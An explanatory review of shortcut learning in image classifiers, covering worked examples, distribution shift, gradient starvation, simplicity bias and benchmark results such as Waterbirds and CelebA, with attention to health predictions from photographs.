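# Shortcut learning in image classifiers and the reliability of health predictions from photographs

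## What a shortcut is and how image classifiers are tested

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a category, such as "cow" or "pneumonia", usually with a number for how strongly the picture fits. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rule from labelled examples instead of getting it from a programmer. Shortcut learning occurs when that rule relies on something that merely accompanied the category in the examples, such as a background, a brand of camera or a pen mark on the skin. Such a classifier can do very well on pictures from the collection it was trained on but badly on pictures from anywhere else. The problem matters particularly in medicine, where researchers train networks to predict diagnoses, blood values and survival from photographs of faces, eyes and skin.

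### From pixels to a score

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The network passes this grid through many layers of arithmetic. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) describes a common two-part design. An encoder condenses the picture into a much shorter list of numbers, called features, and a classification head computes a weighted sum of them. A final step converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The user picks a threshold, such as 0.5, and treats every picture that scores above it as positive.

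The target is whatever the model should predict. It can also be a quantity, which the head then outputs directly. *FaceAge, a deep learning system to estimate biological age from face photographs* (Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind with two networks. One finds the face in the photograph, and the other turns the face into a list of features and computes an age from them.

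Training sets the weights. The network scores a batch of labelled pictures, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the scores are, and an algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This repeats many thousands of times. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. For a picture with label $y$ (1 for ill, 0 for healthy) and score $p$ it is

$$-\left[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

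so an ill patient with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the total, and an ill patient with a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Ordinary training (the technical name is empirical risk minimisation) means finding weights that make the average loss over the training set as low as possible. Nothing in the formula refers to the reason why a picture deserves its label.

Developers typically divide their labelled data into training, validation and test sets. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes their roles. Developers use the training set to fit the model's weights and the validation set to monitor training and catch overfitting, which is the memorising of details peculiar to the training pictures. They use the test set only at the end, to estimate performance on unseen pictures. An internal test set contains held-out pictures from the same source as the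 training pictures. External validation uses pictures from another hospital, country, device or period.

### The cow and the grass

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts. In its best-known example, most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass. A network that does this will recognise cows in a pasture but miss a cow on a beach.

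The photographs behind the example come from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial recognition service on pictures of cows. The service labeled cows in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a picture taken on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A handful of pictures cannot show that the missing grass caused the error, since a cow on a beach may also be small in the frame or stand at an odd angle.

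Geirhos and colleagues therefore built an example they fully controlled. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions. At least three cues would have been enough to classify the training pictures: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and location. People use shape, but nothing in the training pictures favored it over the other cues, and location was probably easier for the network to extract.

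Geirhos and colleagues use cases like this to define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a misleading correlation in the data becomes a shortcut once a model bases its decisions on it. Some of these correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds living near water, while others come from how the data were collected, as when a signature on the picture happens to coincide with one kind of bird.

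### Disease signs, proxies and shortcuts

Researchers do not agree on what makes a cue illegitimate. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) sorted the reasons that machine-learning papers give for objecting to a cue. The most common, found in about 44% of the papers, was that the cue fails to carry over to new data. Others were that the cue is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it is harmful (28%) and that a human would not use it (18%), with some papers giving more than one reason. In medicine these standards easily conflict. Grey hair, for example, is spurious by the standard of relevance because it is no part of heart disease, but it still carries over to new data because grey-haired people have more heart disease nearly everywhere.

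A *disease sign* is a visible feature that the condition itself produces, such as pallor in anaemia. A *proxy* is a real trait of the person, such as age or weight, that correlates with the target but may not do so in another population. A *shortcut* is a cue whose link to the target comes from how the data were collected, or from another circumstance that can change when the classifier is used. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) gives the example of a chest drain on an X-ray. The drain correlates with a collapsed lung because a doctor has already found and treated the collapse.

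Many proxies and shortcuts arise from a confounder, a factor linked to both the image and the target that makes the two correlate even though the image doesn't show the target. Castro and colleagues give the example of sunlight, which damages skin cells and raises vitamin D. Vitamin D levels therefore predict skin damage, but in this example vitamin D pills would not affect the damaged cells.

Smoking plays the same role for faces and lung cancer. It is a major cause of the disease, and as Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) notes, it also wrinkles and thins the skin and changes the complexion. In Bontempi and colleagues' study of Dutch cancer patients, FaceAge's estimates, relative to true age, were about 2.8 years higher for current smokers than for former smokers and people who had never smoked. Dermatology Times' *Twin study shows smoking prematurely ages face* describes a study in which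 three judges viewed photographs of 79 pairs of twins with different smoking histories. Where only one twin smoked, the judges picked the smoker as the older-looking one 57% of the time, according to Newsday's *Study of twins shows how smoking ages the face*, which is only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

Suppose a model is meant to rank the adults of a town by their risk of dying within ten years. Smokers die earlier, so a model that gives higher scores to smokers' faces is ranking people correctly. It will probably do so in another town too, if smoking is about as common and as visible there.

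Now suppose the model should find people who have lung cancer today. In an invented example, a hospital photographs 100 lung cancer patients, 80 of them smokers, and 100 healthy volunteers, 20 of them smokers. The rule "a smoker's face means cancer" is right for 160 of the 200 people, or 80%. A clinic then applies the rule to 1,000 heavy smokers, of whom 20 have cancer. The rule flags all 1,000, so it is wrong about 980 of them and doesn't help the clinic decide which 20 need a scan. It also misses every cancer among people who never smoked.

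A smoker's face is a proxy for risk in the town, but it worked as a shortcut to the diagnosis in the hospital's collection, partly because smoking causes cancer and partly because of whom the hospital recruited as healthy. The faces and the biology are the same in both uses, so examining the photograph more closely will not show whether the face is a proxy or a shortcut. That depends on what the classifier is meant to predict and on the people it is used on.

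### How the data can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Here, $X$ is the image, $Y$ is the target and $P$ is how often something occurs.

*The target becomes more or less common.* In a prevalence shift, $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same, so ill people look the way they did before. Prevalence can vary widely between datasets. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases at Duke University were malignant, 27 of 103 at Emory University, and 447 of 449 in a dataset named iCAD. If a classifier caught 80% of malignant masses and cleared 80% of benign ones at every site, a mass it flagged would have about a 77% probability of being malignant at Duke and 59% at Emory.

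In a covariate shift, the distribution of images, $P(X)$, changes, but the probability of each label given the image, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations as the common causes. For photographs, the equivalents would be phone cameras, lighting and skin tones.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, point out that a light recalibration of the model's scores often repairs a prevalence shift but can make matters much worse when the real cause is a new scanner. A scanner change is often hard to detect from the scores alone. In one of their tests, with 250 mammography exams, comparing the distribution of scores detected only 25% of scanner changes. Comparing image features detected at least 80%,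 as long as the features came from a trained network.

*The cue and the target stop going together.* *Change is Hard* (2023) defines a spurious correlation as this shift, in which an attribute goes with the label in training but not in the test. *Mind the GAP* (2024) describes the shift by dividing the pictures into groups by label and cue. The proportions of these groups differ between the training data and the data in use.

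A set of 200 pictures (invented numbers again) has 100 of cows, 95 on grass and 5 on sand, and 100 of camels, 95 on sand and 5 on grass. The rule "grass means cow" gets 190 of the 200 right, or 95%. If the pairing is reversed, so that 95 cows stand on sand and 95 camels on grass, the same rule gets 10 right, or 5%. Half the pictures still show cows and half still show grass, so checking the two proportions separately would not reveal the change.

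Castro and colleagues distinguish other kinds of shift, such as changes in how annotators assign labels and in how a disease appears in the body. A change in how often the cue and the target occur together matters most for shortcuts.

### Why a random split keeps the shortcut

Researchers usually make an internal test set by shuffling one collection of pictures and setting part of it aside. If the 200 pictures of cows and camels are shuffled and split in half, each half will have roughly the same mixture, with many cows on grass and few on sand. The grass rule scores about 95% on the test half, and so does a model that recognises the animals themselves but errs one time in twenty. Collecting 200,000 pictures in the same way would make these scores more precise, but as Geirhos and colleagues stress, no amount of testing on such data can tell the two apart.

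A random split is a good test for memorisation. A network that has memorised individual training pictures will fail on the held-out half, because the details of those pictures do not recur there. A network that relies on grass can still pass, because grass appears in both halves.

Telling the rules apart requires pictures in which the cue no longer matches the target, and the simplest way to find them is to use another source. Beery and colleagues used pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by passing animals, at 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and at nine new locations. It misclassified 19.06% of the pictures from the familiar locations and 41.04% of those from the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so differences in species probably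 do not explain the gap.

The background is a likely cause of the higher error in new places, but it cannot be the only one. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, the error fell to 8.14% in familiar places and 19.56% in new ones, which is still more than double. A drop in accuracy on outside data shows that the classifier depended on something specific to its training data, but does not identify it.

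### Four measures of performance

Plain accuracy depends on the threshold and on the mix of people in the test, so studies of health prediction mostly report other figures.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. If three ill people score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three healthy people score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the ill person scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. AUROC depends heavily on who the healthy people are, but not on how common the illness is. Counting ties as half, the smoker's-face rule has an AUROC of 0.80 in the hospital's collection but 0.5 among the heavy smokers, who all get the same score.

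Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups defined by label and cue. The grass rule is right for all 95 cows on grass and all 95 camels on sand, and wrong for all 5 cows on sand and all 5 camels on grass, so its average accuracy is 95% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. To compute worst-group accuracy, someone has to know the cue and record it for every test picture.

The correlation coefficient, $r$, applies when the target is a quantity. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, not whether they agree. If three patients have haemoglobin values of 10, 12 and 14 and a model predicts 13, 15 and 17, then $r$ is 1 even though every prediction is off by 3. A correlation can also be statistically significant but weak. In 1,295 patients, Bontempi and colleagues found $r=-0.0999$ between body mass index and how much older than their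 age the patients looked. If the two were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation this strong less than once in 10,000 tries, yet body mass index accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how much older the patients looked ($r^2 \approx 0.01$).

The hazard ratio compares the death rates of two groups over the same period. If 10 in 100 people die per year in one group and 5 in 100 in another, the hazard ratio is about 2. For FaceAge, the hazard ratio was 1.151 per decade of apparent age, after adjustment for true age, sex and type of tumour. This means that, as a group, patients who looked ten years older died at a rate about 15% higher than otherwise similar patients. If the ratio stays constant over time, and two otherwise similar patients look ten years apart in age, the older-looking one has about a 54% chance (1.151/2.151) of dying first.

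## Why training settles on the easier cue

When training photographs contain both a disease sign and a shortcut, a network may rely on the shortcut because it predicts the labels better in the training data, so relying on it gives the lowest loss. Networks also learn shortcuts that predict worse than the disease sign, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights to lower the loss, learns strong cues faster than faint ones.

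### When the shortcut predicts better

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a hospital wants to detect anaemia from photographs of faces. It photographs 1,000 ill people, mostly on the ward, and 1,000 healthy people, mostly elsewhere. The background agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of the photographs, and pallor agrees with it in 80%. Among people with the same diagnosis, pallor is equally common in both places, so the two cues are independent given the label. The collection then looks like this:

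| Background | Pallor | Ill | Healthy | Probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | Yes | 760 | 10 | 99% |
| Ward | No | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| Elsewhere | Yes | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Elsewhere | No | 10 | 760 | 1% |

Before anyone looks at the photograph, the odds of illness are 1 to 1. A ward background is 19 times as common among the ill as among the healthy (95% against 5%), and a lack of pallor is a quarter as common (20% against 80%). For someone on the ward who isn't pale, the odds of illness are therefore 19 × 1/4 = 4.75 to 1, or a probability of 83%. For a pale person photographed elsewhere, the same calculation gives 17%. So with a threshold of 0.5, the best possible decision follows the background in every row of the table, and pallor changes only the score.

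The training procedure is working as designed, so a bigger network, longer training or a million more photographs from the same hospital would only bring the model closer to a rule based on the easier cue.

Let $q$ be the share of photographs in which the background agrees with the diagnosis once the model is in use. The accuracy of the background rule is $q$. A rule that uses pallor alone stays at 80%, as long as the disease looks the same. At the hospital, $q$ is 0.95, so the background rule is 15 points more accurate. The two rules are equally accurate at $q=0.8$. If a clinic photographs everyone against the same wall, and half of them are ill, then $q=0.5$ and the background rule is no better than guessing. Whatever $q$ is, the background rule misclassifies every ill person photographed away from the ward and every healthy person photographed on it, including those in the hospital's own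 test set. The pallor rule classifies 80% of those people correctly.

The background decides every prediction because the photographs show only one disease sign, pallor. If they showed three independent signs, each as reliable as pallor, a person on the ward with none of them would have odds of illness of 19/64, or a 23% probability, and the best rule would predict that the person is healthy despite the background. Two such signs would not be enough, because the odds would be 19/16, which still favors illness.

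Relying on a shortcut can also improve test results even when the label depends only on the real cue. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analysed linear regression on inputs with a core part, such as a boat, and a spurious part, such as the blue water behind it. To measure reliance on the water, they replaced the boat with an unrelated object and computed how closely the output still followed the original label. With plenty of data and no penalty on large weights (regularisation), reliance was close to zero. Developers usually add this penalty because it often improves accuracy on new pictures, but it also shifts some weight from the boat to the correlated water. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty with the lowest loss on test data from the same source lies in a range where reliance on the water is positive and increases with the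 penalty. The proof assumes a linear rule and normally distributed data, though their experiments on coloured digits and small photographs agreed with it. A developer who chooses the penalty using an internal test set may therefore increase the model's reliance on the shortcut.

### When the disease sign is never wrong

In many image tasks, the real cue is enough to determine the label. The hair in a photograph determines whether the label should be "blond", so the best predictor on the training data does not need the background or the person's gender. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call these perception tasks in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They point out that networks trained in the ordinary way still rely on shortcuts in these tasks, which the ward calculation cannot explain.

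A second calculation can, at least in part. Logistic regression is the simplest classifier of this kind: its score is a weighted sum of the cues. Let $y$ be +1 for an ill person and −1 for a healthy one. The background $x_b$ is +1 or −1 and agrees with $y$ in 95% of pictures. The disease sign $x_s$ is always $0.3y$, so it is faint but never wrong. The score is $f = w_b x_b + w_s x_s$ and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-yf})$, which is the cross-entropy loss written for labels of ±1. Both weights start at zero. The first step, with learning rate $\eta$, then adds to each weight

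$$\frac{\eta}{2}\times \text{the average of } yx .$$

The average is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the background and 0.3 for the sign. A cue's contribution to the score is its weight times its size, so the contributions are in the ratio 0.9 × 1 to 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.9 to 0.09. After one step, the background has ten times the influence of the sign, even though the sign is always right, and the model misclassifies exactly the 5% of pictures whose background points to the wrong class.

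In general, a cue of size $B$ that agrees with the label in a share $p$ of pictures contributes in proportion to $(2p-1)B^2$, so its size matters far more than its reliability. Raising the agreement from 95% to 100% increases the contribution by about a tenth, while doubling the size quadruples it. The calculation adapts one from *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020), which showed that the first training steps change the shortcut's weight by $(2p-1)B$.

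The model recovers in this small example. The loss cannot approach zero while the model misclassifies 5% of the pictures, so later steps increase the weight on the sign. With a learning rate of 1, it takes roughly 250 steps before the sign outweighs the background and the model classifies the last pictures correctly. But some weight on the background remains for a very long time. In a simplified version of this set-up, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the shortcut's contribution, relative to that of the real cue, shrinks only as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger. At a rate of $1/\ln t$, increasing training from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000 only halves the shortcut's relative contribution.

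The researchers also tested for the effect in real networks. They made a control set with two copies of every image, one with an added cue that matched the label and one with a cue that opposed it. Then they duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. This added no new images, so the objects were as easy or hard to recognise as before. Two networks relied more on the added cue after the duplication: a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, and a ResNet, which is a deeper network, trained on small colour photographs.

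The size of a cue is harder to define in a photograph. A ward background is probably a larger cue than pallor, because it fills much of the frame while pallor is a slight change in skin colour, but nobody can confirm this from the picture alone, since size in a deep network depends on how strongly a cue changes the network's internal features. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it), and finds that which cue a network uses depends on both.

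### Gradient starvation

The same example shows why the faint sign takes so long to catch up. Each picture pulls on the weights in proportion to how wrong its score still is. At the start the pull is 0.5 for every picture. Suppose the background's contribution to the score has grown to 2.94. The 95% of pictures in which the background is right now have a probability of 0.95 for the correct label, and their pull has dropped to 0.05. The other 5% have a pull of 0.95 each, but there are few of them. Ignoring what the sign itself has contributed so far, the total pull towards the sign is

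$$0.95\times 0.05 + 0.05\times 0.95 = 0.095 ,$$

which is about a fifth of what it was. Half of it comes from one picture in twenty. If the background agreed with every label, those pictures would not exist and the pull would fade towards zero.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defined it exactly: one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. It proved that this happens whenever two features of unequal strength are coupled, which roughly means that they occur in overlapping sets of examples. The loss in the proof includes a penalty on large weights, so the result describes where training ends up, not only how fast it gets there.

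The proof covers two classes and two weakly coupled features in the neural tangent kernel regime, where a network is so wide that its weights barely move during training, which makes its output practically a linear function of them. Networks in actual use change their internal features considerably as they learn, so *Gradient Starvation* also includes experiments with ordinary networks. In one, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two crescents of points. When the crescents interlocked, it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a small shift left a narrow gap between them, a nearly straight boundary was enough, and the network stopped using the vertical coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation made no difference.

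In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained a classifier on text rather than images to recognise toxic comments. They measured how strongly each example influenced training by recording the size of its gradient. The gradients from examples that fitted the shortcut soon vanished, while those from examples that did not fit it started high and decayed later.

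Starvation isn't always harmful. *Gradient Starvation* notes that if the dominant feature is as reliable in use as in training, the starved features might only have led to overfitting.

### Simplicity bias

So far both cues could be read with a weighted sum and differed only in size and reliability. Cues also differ in how complicated a rule they require. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured this by counting the straight pieces in the boundary between the classes. If one class has high values of a cue and the other has low values, the boundary needs only one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the scale, it needs four, and the cue counts as more complex.

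Shah and colleagues trained networks on data in which several cues of different complexity each predicted the label perfectly. In the image version, every picture had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph below. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify the pictures perfectly. Swapping the photographs at random between test pictures barely changed the networks' scores, but swapping the digits made their predictions useless. The networks were able to learn the photographs, since one of the four reached 95.4% when the photographs were the only cue. On artificial data, a network used one simple cue and ignored 249 complex ones.

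In a more surprising experiment, the simple cue allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex cue allowed 100%. Small networks still used only the simple cue and scored about 95% on new data, even after an extensive search over training settings. Without the simple cue, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. So a shortcut can lower accuracy even on data from the same source as the training data. This result may not fully apply to the ward example. The simple cue was uninformative for a tenth of the data but never systematically wrong, whereas the ward background indicates the wrong answer in 5% of pictures, and those pictures keep changing the weights during training.

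Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, using a different loss (the hinge loss) and a dataset with one simple cue, one slightly more complex cue and many columns of noise. They conjecture that the result extends to real photographs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain that researchers rely on artificial pictures because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, and in datasets they build themselves they know the features in advance. Nobody can count the straight pieces that a network needs to detect pallor or a hospital ward, so the claim that the ward is simpler rests on intuition.

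The bias is sometimes less extreme than in these experiments. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) followed networks trained on coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut. The networks learned the colour quickly, but later in training they relied mainly on the digit's shape. Training on smaller batches of pictures weakened the reliance on colour, and adding random noise to the pictures strengthened it.

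Researchers also disagree about where the bias comes from. Most of the accounts here attribute it to gradient descent, but *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a rival view, based on the finding that networks with random, untrained weights already tend to compute simple functions. If that view is right, part of the bias is built into the network's design, and a better training algorithm would not remove all of it.

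### Margins and memorised exceptions

Researchers have also studied where training ends up if it runs for a very long time. A picture's margin is the size of its score, made positive if the classification is right and negative if it is wrong. When a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, cross-entropy training slowly approaches the max-margin classifier. This classifier's weights have the smallest sum of squares of any weights that give every training picture a margin of at least 1.

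When the background and the flawless sign are the only features, the max-margin classifier gives the background no weight. Any weight on the background would lower the margins of the exceptions, and the sign would need extra weight to make up for it. This makes it puzzling that long-trained networks still use shortcuts.

Puli and colleagues showed that adding noise is enough to make a model favor a shortcut over a flawless cue. Each of their 1,000 training examples consisted of 300 numbers, including a shortcut of size 10 that agreed with the label 90% of the time and a flawless cue of size 1. The other 298 were pure noise. After up to 50,000 passes through the data, a linear model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. On new examples, the model was right about 90% of the time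 when the shortcut was right and about 30% of the time when the shortcut was wrong.

The model had used the shortcut for the majority and memorised the hundred or so exceptions by their noise. Memorising works because the noise in any one example is nearly unrelated to the noise in the others. Weights tailored to the exceptions raise those examples' margins in proportion to the number of noise columns, but shift the other examples' margins only in proportion to the square root of that number. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the flawless cue if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, the noise has enough columns, and the shortcut is large enough. Real photographs have plenty of incidental detail that could serve as noise, such as a fold in a pillow or a shadow on a wall.

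Nagarajan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from real images. When they fitted max-margin classifiers to digits and small photographs, the weights had to grow with the number of pictures, presumably because a larger set contains more odd cases. Fitting a few exceptions by shape therefore takes smaller weights than fitting the whole collection by shape. The classifier with the smallest weights uses the shortcut for most pictures and the shapes for the rest. If $r$ is the size of the weights needed for the exceptions divided by the size needed for the whole collection, and the shortcut is ±1, the shortcut's weight is at least $1-2\sqrt{r}$. For $r=0.04$, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then changes a score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify any picture with a margin of 1.

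This theorem by Nagarajan and colleagues applies to linear classifiers and assumes that the real cue is never wrong, looks the same everywhere and is independent of the shortcut given the label. Under these conditions, they showed that two mechanisms account for the failures, namely slow convergence and the ease of fitting exceptions to the shortcut. They expect further mechanisms in deep networks and stress that no single one explains every case.

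The assumption of a flawless cue suits hair colour and handwritten digits better than medicine. A face does not fully determine a haemoglobin value, let alone survival, so a health classifier probably has both problems: the shortcut adds real information, and gradient descent gives it too much weight. As in the ward example, more photographs from the same hospital don't help with the first problem, but more data can reduce the second. In artificial data with 1,026 features and a nearly flawless cue, Li and colleagues found that logistic regression put significant weight on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples, and much less after that.

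### Model size

Larger networks can memorise more, so they might rely more heavily on shortcuts. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). They used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is correlated with being female, and Waterbirds, in which the kind of bird is correlated with the background. They modified the loss to give rare groups, such as blond men, as much total weight as common ones. On CelebA, the error in the worst group was 25.6% for the smallest network and more than 60% for networks large enough to fit every training picture. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for the best small model and 42.4% for the best large one. The average error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model.

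Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of pictures a model has to memorise. In the ward example, a model has to memorise 100 exceptions out of 2,000 photographs if it follows the background, and 400 if it follows pallor. If training favours the solution with less memorising, a model large enough to memorise either set will follow the background. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, so when the loss gives them extra weight, the model has to find a cue that works for them too.

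Their simulations support this account. Larger models did worse only when exceptions were rare and the shortcut was clearer than the real cue. When there were as many exceptions as ordinary cases, the largest models did best. The formal proof assumes much more extreme conditions: a linear model, a nearly noise-free shortcut, and at most one exception in about 2,000 examples.

Small networks can learn shortcuts too. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every network size. Li and colleagues saw no improvement on Waterbirds when they moved from a 50-layer ResNet to a 152-layer one. In the simulation by Puli and colleagues, the model relied on the shortcut even though it had fewer weights than training examples. Bombari and Mondelli, however, proved that a random features model, a simple kind of wide network in which only the last layer learns, behaves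 like linear regression with a penalty whose strength depends on the width. In their account, size affects the shortcut in the same way as the penalty does, not through memorising as such.

### Networks that learn their own features

Most of these proofs describe linear models, or networks that behave like them. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a network with one hidden layer, the simplest kind that learns its own features, without simplifying how it trains. The inputs are long lists of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry alone predicts it. The third entry is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in most examples.

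The response to the shortcut grows exponentially in the first phase of training. In the second phase, the network already classifies most examples with confidence, which slows this growth and keeps the response to the real pattern small. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that accuracy then approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions as the lists get longer. By this point, the network has seen about as many examples as it would have needed to learn the real pattern if there had been no shortcut.

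The proof for the second phase works only if exceptions become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) has a milder condition but a weaker conclusion. It proves that a network learns the shortcut faster early in training if the shortcut's strength times $(2\alpha-1)$ exceeds the real cue's strength, where $\alpha$ is how often the shortcut agrees with the label. This expression is nearly the same as the one in the first-step calculation above. But the proof again assumes that the weights barely move, and it covers only the beginning of training.

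It is less clear what happens later in training when a fixed share of the examples are exceptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that their network eventually learns the real pattern, while a separate set of neurons keeps the shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that once a network has learned the shortcut, the exceptions supply most of the remaining gradient, and that in capable models this can be enough to overcome the preference for the simpler cue. However, the same gradient also drives the memorising that Puli and colleagues observed. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network received new examples at every step, so memorising old ones would not have lowered its loss. A hospital's network trains repeatedly on the same few thousand photographs, so it can lower its loss on the exceptions either by learning what pallor looks like or by memorising those particular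 faces.

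## How well test accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

Researchers test how networks perform beyond their internal test sets using benchmarks, public collections of labelled pictures with an agreed test. In some benchmarks they add the shortcut deliberately, and in others they keep all pictures from a hospital or region out of the training data.

### Benchmarks with a known shortcut

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The classifier must tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, which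 leaves enough pictures of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. To calculate average accuracy for the original mixture, they weight the accuracy on each combination of bird and background by its share of the training set.

They also used CelebA, the celebrity photographs, with hair colour (blond or dark) as the target and gender as the shortcut. Blond men are the rarest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. In a test set with the same proportions, a classifier could misclassify every blond man and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

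Camelyon17 consists of small pictures from slides of breast cancer tissue, and the classifier has to predict whether each picture contains any tumour. The training pictures come from three hospitals and the test pictures from a fourth, where staff stain and scan the slides differently. Nobody planted a cue in the pictures, so we can't tell from a drop in accuracy alone what caused it.

*Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) and Li and colleagues later repeated ordinary training on some of these benchmarks:

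| Benchmark | Study | Average or internal accuracy | Worst group or new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds | *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* | 98.1% | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds | Li and colleagues | 88.8% | 32.2% |
| CelebA | Sagawa and colleagues | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* | 95.3% | 44.9% |
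| CelebA | Li and colleagues | 92.4% | 50.5% |
| Camelyon17 | Li and colleagues | 95.2% | 78.3% |

Two of the three CelebA classifiers did worse on their hardest group than random guessing, which would get 50% right in every group. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained had classified at least 99.9% of the training pictures correctly in every group, so nobody could have detected the problem from training accuracy. Li and colleagues started from random weights, while Sagawa and colleagues started from a network already trained on other photographs. This may explain part of the gap between their Waterbirds scores, though the studies also differed in when they stopped training.

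Across three Waterbirds networks trained by Sagawa and colleagues, average accuracy varied by less than 4 points while worst-group accuracy varied by more than 50. The network in the first row went through the training pictures 300 times and scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Stopping after one pass gave 93.8% and 6.7%. A rule that uses only the background would score 95% and 0%, so after one pass the network had probably learned little beyond that rule. A much stronger penalty on large weights gave 95.7% and 21.3%, which fits Bombari and Mondelli's finding that such a penalty increases reliance on the shortcut.

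Researchers can also change the backgrounds in a trained classifier's test pictures. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao and colleagues did this with ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs from the web. They pasted objects onto backgrounds from other categories, and networks misclassified many objects they had recognised in the original photographs. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background.

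Most classifiers trained with these planted shortcuts still learn something about the target. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes a harsher test with artificial shortcuts in clinical data. When the correlation between shortcut and target was extreme, models trained in the ordinary way relied completely on the shortcut and did worse than chance on test data where that correlation was reversed.

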